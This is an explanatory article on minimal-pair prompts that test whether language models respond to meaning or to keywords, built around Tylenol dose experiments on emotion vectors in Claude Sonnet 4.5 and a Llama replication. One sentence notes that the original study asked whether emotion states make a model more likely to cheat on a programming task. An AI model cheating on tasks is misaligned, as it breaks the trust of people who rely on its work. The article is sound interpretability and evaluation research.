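# Testing whether language models respond to meaning or to keywords: minimal-pair prompts that vary one quantity

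## What a minimal-pair test is and what it is meant to rule out

A minimal-pair test is an experiment to find out which part of a prompt a language model responds to. The experimenter writes two prompts, called a minimal pair, that are identical except for one element, such as a word, a name or a number. The experimenter then gives both to the model and compares the results.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I just took 1000 mg of tylenol for my back pain." Tylenol is an American brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), and 1,000 mg is an ordinary adult dose. A second user sends the same message with only one of its eleven words changed, writing 8000 instead of 1000. 8,000 mg is about twice what an adult should take in a day, and it can seriously damage the liver.

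Two programs could answer these messages in different ways. The first, a keyword matcher, has a list of words that often appear in reports of overdoses. It finds "took" and "tylenol" on the list and returns a warning with the number of a poison line. Both users get the same warning because their messages contain the same listed words. The second program, a reader, combines the number with the unit and the drug, compares the result with what is safe, then reassures the first user and tells the second to go to hospital. Keyword matching means responding to particular words whatever the rest of the prompt makes them mean. A language model can do this without a literal list. It may have learned from its training text that worried replies tend to follow "took" and "tylenol", which has the same effect.

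A single correct answer can't show whether a program reads the message or matches keywords. Given only the 8,000 mg message, both programs correctly raise the alarm. A calm reply to the 1,000 mg message alone is also inconclusive, because a matcher would give it too if its list classed Tylenol as a harmless household product. Only comparing the replies to both messages distinguishes the programs, because the reader's answer changes with the dose and the matcher's can't. The comparison still doesn't rule out a program that raises the alarm at any number above 5,000, which would pass this test but also raise the alarm at a message about walking 8,000 steps.

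A measurable working definition of "responding to meaning" is that the response changes when the meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. A sensitivity test checks the first condition, for example by changing 1000 mg to 8000 mg. An invariance test checks the second, for example by changing 8000 mg to 8 grams. Both tests are needed because a program that changes its answer after every edit would pass the first, and a program that always prints the same warning would pass the second.

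Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a large comparison of 30 models, using the terms equivariance and invariance. They found equivariance harder to test. They could test invariance by automatically adding misspellings and changing capital letters, but they found no general method for making edits that alter meaning, because each edit also needs a new correct answer. They therefore measured equivariance on only two of their 16 core tasks, for which other researchers had already written the edits by hand.

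### Where the method comes from

Linguists used minimal pairs long before language models existed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1946 work for the term. In that work, a minimal pair meant two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning. English "pat" and "bat" are such a pair. Swapping the first sound gives a different word, so the difference between p and b matters in English.

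The design became a test of machine understanding with the Winograd schema. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern) defines a schema as two sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguity that resolves in opposite directions. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. This blocks any shortcut based on sentence structure, such as always choosing the nearest noun. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that a clue outside the changed word favors the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them. The nearest-noun rule therefore has an expected score of 50%, the same as guessing.

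A minimal pair controls for the cues that its two members share, but not for a cue that the changed word brings with it. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The inventors of the Winograd schemas banned such sentences. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes their requirement as "Google-proof", meaning that statistical association must not be enough to settle the pronoun. The rule was hard to apply because nobody had specified which body of text should count as evidence of association. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019 a language model had passed 90%, and Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas was no surrogate for commonsense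 reasoning. In a dose test the changed element is the number, so the number itself could bring in a cue that the pair does not control for.

A separate line of work used pairs to test grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) generated 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and counted a model as correct when it gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The pairs were meant to rule out reliance on local word statistics. A model based only on how often short runs of words occur scored 61.2%, compared with 81.5% for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 88.6% for individual people. GPT-2 still relied partly on this shortcut, since its accuracy on agreement was 22 points lower when a noun that differed in number from the subject stood between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake".

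These scores depend on careful matching, because a sentence's probability also falls with its length and the rarity of its words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that the pairs have to control for both. In a grammatical pair, one sentence is always defective, whereas both Tylenol messages are good English but call for different replies.

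Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used the second arrangement, two sound texts with different right answers, in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. Some workers added a sarcastic aside, and some changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A simple classifier that adds up weights for individual words judged 80% of the original reviews correctly but only 51% of the rewritten ones, which is about chance. Its weights explain the drop, because they treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint, and a film's genre stays the same when the reviewer's opinion changes.

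BERT, a Google language model from 2018, fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. But on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, even a version of BERT trained on 500,000 examples fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when workers rewrote the first sentence. Evidently, a model that responds to meaning in one task can still rely on shortcuts in another.

Gardner and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to ten existing test collections and called each cluster of edited examples a contrast set. In one popular collection that tests whether a second sentence follows from a first, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does, so a model can score well by treating those words as a sign that it doesn't. Ordinary test questions have the same pattern, so revealing this shortcut takes an edit that keeps the word "cat" but changes the right answer. Several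 of the edits changed quantities, such as "two" dogs to "three" in a picture caption, and "twice the number of dogs" to "three times". On a reading test that requires arithmetic, the edits lowered a strong model's score from 79.9 to 54.2 out of 100. To check that the edits hadn't simply made the questions harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

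They also acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", a limit that applies to every test of this kind. A failure proves that the model's rule differs from the correct one near that example, but a pass proves much less because nobody can write out every nearby variant.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a kit for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. It includes invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional expectation tests, in which an edit should push the output a particular way. Google's commercial service for rating the sentiment of a text failed both kinds. Swapping one place name for another changed its rating in 20.8% of cases, and adding an insult such as "You are lame" to a tweet made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6%. CheckList also popularised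 templates, which are fixed prompts with slots for different values, so that one sentence yields hundreds of cases.

A directional test checks the relation between two outputs, so nobody has to know the correct value of either. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) traces this advantage to an older technique called metamorphic testing. For example, a chatbot's response should express more alarm at 8,000 mg of Tylenol than at 1,000 mg, even though there is no correct level of alarm for either dose. The failure rates above are for systems from around 2019, which current models have long surpassed, but the test design is still in use.

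### Varying a quantity instead of a word

Earlier minimal pairs had also involved numbers, though often as one kind of edit among many, or in a different role. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) built pairs of puzzles about invented number systems that differed in one rule, such as whether the digits run from left to right or from right to left. They wanted to find out which rule made such puzzles hard, and could rule out the ones they tested because the better models solved every pair. A dose test instead keeps the rules fixed and varies the amount.

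Changing a number has two advantages over swapping a word. The first is that the vocabulary stays the same. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" introduces a word that tends to appear near different words, which is how word association became a usable cue again in the Winograd schemas. Replacing 1000 with 8000 introduces no new word, so a matcher that relies on the drug's name, the verb or the mention of pain would treat both prompts the same. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, chose their Tylenol template for this reason, to keep the text of the prompt "nearly constant" while its seriousness changed. The text is not fully constant because the digits are part of it.

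The second advantage is that quantities come in a graded series. There is no halfway point between "feared" and "advocated", but between 1,000 and 8,000 mg there are as many doses as the experimenter cares to try. Plotting the response against the dose gives a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, and the accounts predict different shapes:

- A matcher on the drug's name gives a flat line, high or low.
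- A reader gives a line that stays low through ordinary doses, climbs somewhere around the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, and may level off once the message already describes an emergency.
- A program that reacts to how long the number looks gives a step between 9,999 and 10,000, where nothing medically interesting happens.

Testing more doses also makes a correct order less likely to arise by chance. If the output is unrelated to the dose, two doses will come out in the right order half the time, but six will do so only once in 720 tries, because six items have 6! = 720 possible orders.

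A flat line doesn't by itself show that a model is matching keywords. A model that combined the number, unit and drug correctly but didn't know how much Tylenol is too much would produce one too. The method also tests only meanings that involve amounts, which leaves out much of what a reader has to understand, such as who did what to whom.

### Measuring inside the model

The readout of such a test is whatever the experimenter measures. It can be the model's written answer, the probability the model gives to a particular next word, or something internal to the model.

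A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. It processes these tokens in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer builds on the activations from earlier layers, and the model uses the last layer's activations to compute the next token. Because a token's activation can include information from earlier tokens, the activation at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole message, including the dose.

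Researchers can look in these lists for traces of a concept. To do so for fear, they collect texts that express fear, average the model's activations over them, and subtract a comparison average taken over other texts:

v = (average activation on texts that express the concept) − (comparison average)

The result, v, is a concept vector, the direction in which activations tend to shift when fear is in the text. For a new prompt with activation a, the projection of a onto v measures how far a lies in that direction. The projection is a single number, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of a and v, divided by the length of v. A tool that reads a property from activations is called a probe. Some probes are projections, as here, and others are small trained classifiers.

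An internal readout can pick up differences that don't show in the answer. A chatbot trained to be cautious may attach the same medical warning to any message about a drug, so its replies to 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg could look much alike even if its activations differ sharply. But a probe can also respond only to keywords. Stories about frightened people are full of words like "scream" and "blood", and a vector built from them might respond to those words alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and employs Sofroniew and colleagues, describes the Tylenol prompts as a check on whether its emotion vectors "pick up on more than just surface-level cues". The minimal pairs in that experiment therefore test the probe as well as the model.

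## The Tylenol dose experiment and a replication on an open model

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their dose tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. They wanted to know whether the model has internal representations of emotion concepts and whether these change its behavior, for instance by making it more likely to cheat on a programming task. The dose prompts were one of several checks on whether the vectors they had found respond to what a message means, which is a separate question from whether the vectors represent emotions at all. How much the check can prove depends on how they built the vectors.

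### Building the emotion vectors

They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. They supplied 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence or a tenant who receives an eviction notice, and asked for 12 stories per topic and emotion, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 altogether. To check the stories, they read ten for each of thirty emotions.

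The story prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the character's fear through actions, bodily sensations, speech, thoughts and circumstances. Without the ban, the "afraid" vector might have detected only the word "afraid". The sample stories for "afraid" still share stock phrases about tight chests, racing hearts and shaking hands. But the Tylenol prompts contain none of these phrases, and none of the 100 topics involves an overdose, so the vector can't respond to the dose by matching wording from its stories.

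The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations at each layer. Within each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, because the first few sentences may not yet show how the character feels. Averaging again over an emotion's stories gives one list of numbers per emotion, m₁ to m₁₇₁. The vector for emotion e is the difference between its own average and the average across all the emotions:

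v_e = m_e − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in Claude's style. It also removes the effect of topic, since the stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics. Eviction notices, for example, appear as often in the calm stories as in the terrified ones, so they can't bias either vector.

Because each vector is a difference from the common mean, the 171 vectors add up to zero. For any activation a, the products a · v_e therefore also add up to zero, so a prompt that raises "afraid" must lower at least one other emotion. "Calm" is a likely candidate, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for opposite emotions point partly in opposite directions. If the dose curves show "calm" falling as "afraid" rises, the fall is largely the same observation as the rise and shouldn't count as independent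 confirmation.

The last step was a cleanup. The raw vectors sometimes reacted to things that had nothing to do with emotion, so the researchers generated a set of deliberately flat dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, about programming, facts, work tasks and household how-to questions. They applied principal component analysis to the activations on these dialogues. This is a standard technique for finding the directions along which a set of data varies most. They kept the top directions, u₁ to u_k, that together account for 50% of the variation, and removed from each emotion vector the part that lies along them:

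v_e (cleaned) = v_e − (v_e · u₁)u₁ − … − (v_e · u_k)u_k

After this, the vectors no longer reflect the main ways in which unemotional texts differ from one another. The researchers report that the cleanup reduced token-to-token jitter and didn't change their qualitative findings. But if activations drift in a consistent direction whenever a number in the prompt gets bigger, the cleanup removes that direction only to the extent that it is among the main directions of variation in the neutral dialogues, which weren't designed to vary the size of numbers.

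Sofroniew and colleagues map the emotion vectors and find that fear lies near anxiety and joy near excitement. The main axis of the map runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and it has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings for the 45 emotions that also appear in an older psychological study. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the construction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without chatbot training and got a correlation of 0.72. But the correlation was already 0.48 at the embedding layer, where every token still has a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on its neighbors. A program that looks words up one at a time could therefore reproduce a good part of the map. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this and call the map a sanity check. The dose prompts are a harder test, because looking up "took", "tylenol"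 and "pain" gives the same result at every dose.

Hollowell also found that in ordinary documents containing a vector's own emotion word, the vector responded most strongly to that word only 6.1% of the time. So the vectors are not detectors for their own names, at least in Gemma. But at least 52% of them peaked on tokens with no conceptual content, so it is risky to judge what a vector represents from the words where it responds most strongly. Holding the words fixed and changing one number avoids that problem.

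### Reading the vectors just before the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues presented each dose prompt as a user's message, followed by the word "Assistant" and a colon. They took the readout at that colon, the last token before the model begins its reply, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Because the colon is the same in every prompt, any difference between the activations there must have come from earlier tokens.

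The readout is the cosine similarity between the activation and the emotion vector, which is the activation's projection onto the vector divided by the activation's length. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures only how closely the two directions agree.

A test on eight prompts supports taking emotion readings at the colon rather than at the end of the user's message. In these prompts, the user's mood differs from the mood one would expect in the reply. In one, a user reports weeks of sharp chest pains and is sure they are nothing to worry about. The researchers compared readings at both places with readings on the first 20 tokens of the model's reply. Readings at the colon correlated with those on the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The two places correlated with each other at only 0.11. Eight prompts are few, but they suggest that a reading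 at the colon mostly reflects the tone of the coming answer. A rise in "afraid" there most likely means that the model is about to write something worried, rather than that it has registered the user's fear.

### The first experiment: raising the dose

In the first experiment, the researchers filled in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. They also varied the number in other templates, including one about hours without food or drink, where the number also changes how strongly a person might react.

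Sofroniew and colleagues report that "afraid" became increasingly active and "calm" declined as the claimed dose rose to life-threatening levels. The cosines are small, roughly between −0.08 and 0.08 across the templates. Their size is no reason to dismiss them, because the activation at the colon has to carry everything the model needs for its next word, and any single direction will account for only a little of it.

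Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from these curves that the vectors follow a "semantic interpretation" of the prompt and not "surface-level lexical or numerical patterns". The lexical part of this claim is well supported, since a vector that responded only to the words would have given a flat line. The Tylenol curve on its own can't exclude a numerical pattern, because the danger rises with the number in that template, and a vector that simply went up with the number would produce a rising line too. Other templates can help exclude one if they link larger numbers to different emotions.

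### The second experiment: a cheerful overdose

The second experiment appears later in the paper, where the researchers ask how emotion readings change from layer to layer. This time the user is cheerful. They open with "I feel really great right now", say they have just taken 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol and all the pain is gone, and ask for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose.

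This comparison focused on the "terrified" vector. At the changed digit, the early layers showed no clear systematic difference between the versions. The difference grew in later layers, where "terrified" was higher in the 8000 mg version. The difference was sharpest at the colon before the reply.

The cheerful message is a better test than the back-pain message because its wording suggests happiness. The back-pain message already sounds concerning because someone is in pain and has taken a drug. A vector that mixed a little keyword matching with a little sensitivity to numbers might do quite well on it. In the cheerful message, a program that relied on "great" and "pain is gone" would report happiness at both doses. Reaching "terrified" requires combining the 8 with the zeros, the unit and the drug, and letting the result override everything the user says about feeling wonderful. The dose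 also changes the meaning of the request for more pills, which is a shopping question after 1,000 mg but could be fatal to help with after 8,000 mg.

The wording also shows whose reaction the vector reflects. If the user were frightened, a rise in fear could reflect the user's mood, but this user is delighted in both versions. The difference in fear between versions appears even on tokens inside the user's message, and Sofroniew and colleagues reasonably interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation.

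A smaller advantage is that both doses have four digits, so the vector can't be responding to the number's length. A series from 500 to 8,000 doesn't rule this out at its lower end, where doses below 1,000 have only three digits.

Comparing layers provides evidence that a single readout can't, though it needs careful interpretation. If the difference came from an emotional charge in the digits themselves, it should appear in the early layers at the digit, but those layers showed no difference between 1 and 8. This result is informative because the same kind of measurement does detect emotionally charged words in early layers. In a companion experiment, a user said that a marriage had been "hard" or "good" lately and then described the same anniversary party in the same words. The early layers showed their largest difference at the changed word and almost none over the description of the party,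 while the late layers continued to show a difference there.

Activations at the digit itself can't show whether the model recognizes an overdose, because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. At the 8, the model has processed only that someone feels great and has taken 8 of something. The zeros, the unit and the drug come later. The relevant evidence is in the activations on the words after "Tylenol", which are identical in both versions. If the model has to do some processing to combine the number with its context, those activations should differ between the versions in late layers but not in early ones.

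That work could be combining an 8 with three zeros into a large quantity rather than judging danger, and a response to large quantities in general might also emerge late. The experiment has only two doses, too few to show a curve whose shape could distinguish these explanations. The list of 171 also has many words for fear, including "afraid", "alarmed", "frightened", "panicked", "scared" and "terrified", and the two experiments feature different ones. These vectors probably behave much alike. Still, some of the 171 vectors will differ between almost any two prompts, so the result would be stronger evidence if the researchers had named "terrified" in advance.

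### A replication on Llama 3.1 8B

Outsiders can't rerun these experiments exactly because Anthropic hasn't released Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights or the code. They have to rebuild the procedure on another model and fill in the missing details. Hollowell, who did this for the map of emotions but not for the dose tests, says these include the number of layers in the model, the neutral dialogues, and how the cleanup worked across layers. As evidence that such details can matter a lot, Hollowell cites work in which differences in implementation alone reduced the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03.

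Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first dose experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Hong wrote the software with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and followed the published method where there was one: 171 emotions, 100 topics, 12 stories each, averages from the 50th token, the same subtraction and the same 50% rule for the cleanup. Hong chose layer 21 of 32 to match the published description, "about two-thirds of the way through" the model, and used 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues as the neutral text.

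The match is close but not exact. Hong's list also has 171 emotions, but it includes "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", which are not on Anthropic's list. This slightly changes the mean that the procedure subtracts. Hong took the readout at the last token of the prompt, which corresponds to Anthropic's colon only if the prompt ends with a marker for the reply. Hong describes the readout as a cosine similarity, but the values in the dose charts run from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the large values to the greater length of Llama's activations, but a cosine divides that length out. The charts most likely show plain projections. Projections and cosines would usually show the same trends, unless the length of the activation changes with the dose.

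The vectors passed some basic checks on the new model. They were tested on 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a daughter's first steps or the death of a dog. Of 12 emotions, the intended one had the highest reading in 9 scenarios, and its average rank across all the scenarios was 1.33.

For the dose test, Hong used six templates and four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm), giving 24 combinations. The Tylenol doses ran from 500 to 8,000 mg. For each combination, Hong calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the number in the prompt and the readout. This statistic ranks each set of values from smallest to largest and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the readout rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

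Hong set two criteria:

- **Direction.** The correlation should have the expected sign, so that "afraid", for example, rises with the dose of Tylenol. This held for 19 of 24 combinations, and the pass mark was 17.
- **Strength.** The correlation should be larger than 0.7 in size, whether positive or negative. This held for 20 of 24, and the pass mark was 12.

In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a shorter web version, Hong highlights two of the trends: "afraid" rose with the Tylenol dose and with the hours a person had gone without food or drink. This agrees with the result on Claude, and seeing it again in a much smaller model from another company supports the original finding.

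This result has two limitations. First, Hong chose Llama 3.1 8B because it met the most criteria, 7 out of 11, in a preliminary round that tested several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 30 emotions and far fewer stories. The full replication therefore shows that the effect exists in a model selected for showing similar effects, and it is weaker evidence about open models in general.

Hong also tried steering, which means adding an emotion vector to the activations to see whether behavior changes. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that steering Claude with "blissful" made it favor the activities it was reading about, while "hostile" had the opposite effect. In Llama, the effects were tiny and mostly reversed, with only 3 of 35 vectors shifting preferences in the expected direction. Hong's explanation, which may be right, is that positive emotion vectors made Llama reject unsafe activities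 so firmly that the average fell. Even if a vector's readings change with the dose as expected, adding it to the activations may not change behavior as expected. The dose curves alone show only correlation.

### How strong is 19 out of 24?

Of the 24 trends, 19 ran in the expected direction and 20 were strong. Since five trends ran the wrong way and only four were weak, at least one of the five must have been strong, and all five could have been. In those cases, Llama's readout moved strongly in the opposite direction to Hong's prediction. The strength criterion still counts them as successes because it ignores the sign.

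Next, chance. Suppose the number in the prompt had no reliable effect and each of the 24 trends were equally likely to go up or down. The probability of 19 or more in the expected direction is the number of ways to get 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 or 24 right, divided by all possible outcomes:

(42,504 + 10,626 + 2,024 + 276 + 24 + 1) / 2²⁴ = 55,455 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation treats the 24 trends as independent coin flips. The four emotion readings in each template come from the same activations, and the vectors for the pleasant emotions (happy and calm) point partly away from those for the unpleasant ones (afraid and sad). If the activations shift toward the unpleasant end as the number grows, "afraid" and "sad" will tend to rise while "happy" and "calm" fall. A single chance shift could therefore make all four trends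 correct or all four wrong.

A standard correction shows how much this costs. If c is the correlation between the outcomes within a template, 24 readings in groups of four are worth about

24 / (1 + 3c)

independent ones. With c = 0 they are worth the full 24. With c = 0.5 they are worth fewer than 10, and with c = 1 they are worth 6, one for each template.

Six observations can't prove much. The nearest equivalent of 19 out of 24 is 5 out of 6, and a fair coin gives at least 5 heads in 6 flips with probability 7/64, or about 0.11. Nineteen isn't a multiple of four, so in at least one template some emotions went the expected way and others didn't, which means c is less than 1. But the emotions are closely enough related that the evidence is nearer to six independent observations than to 24. Hong's pass mark of 17 has the same problem. Independent coin flips would reach it about 3% of the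 time, but flips in blocks of four that all landed the same way would reach it about 11% of the time.

Some of the expectations are also debatable. Fear should obviously rise with an overdose, but how sadness should change is less clear. A few of the five misses may be due to wrong predictions rather than faults in the vectors.

The strength result is much harder to attribute to chance. If a template had six values and the readout were unrelated to them, the rank correlation would exceed 0.7 in absolute value for 98 of the 720 possible orders, or about 14%. Chance would therefore produce three or four strong trends out of 24, but Hong found 20. Even allowing for the overlap between emotions, the number in the prompt clearly has a systematic effect on Llama's activations, but it is still unclear whether that effect has anything to do with danger.

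### Why a rank correlation can't identify danger

A rank correlation converts values to ranks, so it shows that the readout went up but not where or by how much. Those details, which make up the shape of the curve, are what would distinguish a response to danger from a response to a growing number.

Three imaginary readouts are each taken at six doses. The first is proportional to the dose. The second stays almost level through the ordinary doses and rises sharply above 4,000 mg, the daily maximum. The third is an alarm that is off up to that maximum and on above it.

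| Dose (mg) | Proportional to the number | Climbs steeply past the maximum | Alarm, off or on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| **Rank correlation with dose** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.83** |

The first readout responds only to the size of the number, so it would treat milligrams of Tylenol, grams of flour and the price of a sofa in the same way. Yet it gets a perfect score, as does the second, which responds as someone who understood the message would. The alarm scores worst, although it separates safe from unsafe doses exactly at the packet's limit. It scores lower because its readings are tied within each group, while the statistic rewards a readout for rising at every step, including the step from 500 to 1,000 mg, where there is no danger.

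Combining several templates can partly make up for this if a larger number means less danger in some of them, because a readout that only followed the number would get those templates wrong. Such a readout could score 24 out of 24 on direction if danger rose with the number in all six templates. It would score 20 if danger fell in one template, 16 if it fell in two, and 12 if it fell in three. How impressive a total of 19 is therefore depends on how many templates are reversed and on whether the misses cluster in them, which the total alone doesn't show. The Tylenol template by itself can't distinguish a response to danger from a response to the number, however many doses are tested, because more milligrams always means more danger. It needs a companion template in which the same numbers are harmless, and a later repeat of the experiment on three models added one about step counts.

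## Writing prompts that differ only in the quantity

A dose experiment can rule out an explanation only if it includes prompts for which that explanation predicts a different response from the others. The experimenter therefore starts by listing the possible explanations. In the Tylenol case, a model might be responding to the drug's name, the size of the number, its length in digits, how odd the number looks beside "mg of tylenol", or the danger. The experimenter then writes down what each explanation predicts for each planned prompt.

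A strong reaction to 8,000 mg is consistent with all five explanations, so a message about taking 1,625 mg over a whole day is more useful. The number looks odd, but the amount is ordinary, equal to five Regular Strength tablets. The response should show alarm if the model is reacting to odd numbers, but not if it is reacting to danger.

### Finding the point where the meaning changes

Ideally, the two numbers are close together but fall on either side of a known threshold that changes their meaning. The voting age in the United States is 18, so "I'm 17 and I want to vote today" calls for a different answer from the same sentence with 18. A model that responded only to the size of the number would treat the two almost alike. The template about hours without food or drink that Sofroniew and colleagues used has no such threshold. The danger grows with the hours, but no official limit marks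 where it begins, so the experimenter can predict only that the model's reaction should get stronger as the hours increase.

Tylenol falls in between. It has official limits, but nobody would expect very different replies to 3,900 and 4,100 mg, so the test doses have to be far from the limit. The US FDA's consumer page *Acetaminophen* gives a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for people aged 12 and over. Product labels can be stricter. Tylenol's directions for its 500 mg Extra Strength caplets allow no more than six (3,000 mg) in 24 hours unless a doctor advises otherwise.

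There is also a limit on how much to take at once. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 everyday questions about doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit, and tested eight language models on them. They used 1,000 mg as the limit for a single dose of acetaminophen. The same amount can therefore be acceptable or excessive, depending on what the message means by it:

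| Amount in the message | As one dose (limit 1,000 mg) | As a day's total (Extra Strength label, 3,000 mg) | As a day's total (general maximum, 4,000 mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | within | within | within |
| 1,000 mg | within | within | within |
| 2,000 mg | over | within | within |
| 3,500 mg | over | over | within |
| 8,000 mg | over | over | over |

The sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" doesn't make clear which column applies. "Just took" suggests a single dose, but the person may have taken more that morning. This ambiguity doesn't matter at 8,000 mg, but in the middle of the series it changes what a correct dose-response curve looks like. An experimenter who expects a rise at 4,000 mg might see one at 2,000 mg and conclude that the model is responding only to the size of the number, when it has correctly treated 2,000 mg as twice the single-dose limit.

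Models can also apply the wrong limit. Kousar and colleagues describe a question about taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini approved these doses because it checked only the daily total of 4,000 mg. An experimenter who had written down only the daily maximum would have marked that answer correct.

Some questions have no correct answer until the user supplies more information. Two annotators labeled each of the 230 questions "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and 42 ended up as ambiguous. In one, a person asks whether to take another 500 mg because the first 500 mg didn't work, without saying when they took the first dose. The eight models recognized between 7.1% and 78.6% of the ambiguous questions. If a dose template leaves out the same information, two models may answer differently because one allows for earlier doses and the other assumes there were none, even if neither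 responds to keywords.

A clearer template would be "In the past 24 hours I've taken {X} mg of Tylenol in total for my back pain, and no other medicine." It rules out other medicine because, as the FDA warns, hundreds of other products contain acetaminophen. Extra words like these are the same at every dose, so they can't produce a difference between doses on their own. But they can increase the level of alarm at every dose, leaving less room for it to rise with the dose, which is a reason to keep them plain.

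A model that hasn't learned the limit can also produce a flatter curve, so the experimenter needs to check whether it has. Asking the model about the limit in a separate conversation is better than stating the limit in the prompt, because a model given the limit only has to compare two numbers. The extra text can also have side effects. When Kousar and colleagues added a sheet of dosing facts to the prompt, accuracy rose for all eight models, but six became worse at recognizing ambiguous questions.

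### Choosing doses with the same number of digits

The doses should fall on both sides of the limit and differ only in amount. A series from 500 to 8000 mg gains a digit at 1000, and a number's length can by itself affect a model's activations. The doses should therefore all have four digits, as 1000 and 8000 do.

Keeping to four digits also affects the wording. If the message describes a single dose, 1,000 mg is the only four-digit amount within the limit. If it describes a day's total, there are more amounts to choose from, because 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 mg are within every daily limit in the table and 5,000 to 9,000 mg exceed them all. The experimenter should leave out 4,000 mg because it is within the general maximum but over the limit on the Extra Strength label.

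The spacing matters as well. Suppose the doses are 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 mg. Each step adds 2,000 mg, but only the middle one crosses the limits. The explanations then make different predictions:

- A readout proportional to the number rises by the same amount at each step.
- A readout that follows ratios, so that every doubling counts the same, rises most at the first step, where the number triples, and least at the last, where it grows by 40%.
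- A readout that follows danger rises more from 3,000 to 5,000 than from 1,000 to 3,000.

This comparison can mislead if the quantities are unevenly spaced. In the series 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 8,000, a readout proportional to the number changes most across the 4,000 limit, because the largest gap between the numbers is there. Even with good spacing, ruling out a model that reacts to any number above 4,000 requires varying a second element, such as the substance.

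Numbers with the same number of digits usually take the same number of tokens, but the experimenter can easily check by running every prompt through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The resulting lists should have the same length and differ only at the number. If a tokenizer puts up to three digits into one token, 500 takes one token and 1000 takes two, so every later word shifts by one position. Punctuation and spacing also matter, since "8,000 mg" and "8000mg" may split differently. Sofroniew and colleagues' cheerful template avoids these problems because only the first digit changes.

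Changing the number can also change the grammar, which is easy to miss. "1 tablet" and "8 tablets" differ in the noun as well as the number, as do "1 hour" and "8 hours". The abbreviation "mg" avoids this problem because it has the same form after any number.

### Writing many templates

A single odd phrase can make the result from one template misleading. Extra readings from the same prompts add little evidence, as with Hong's 24 trends, so getting more evidence requires more templates.

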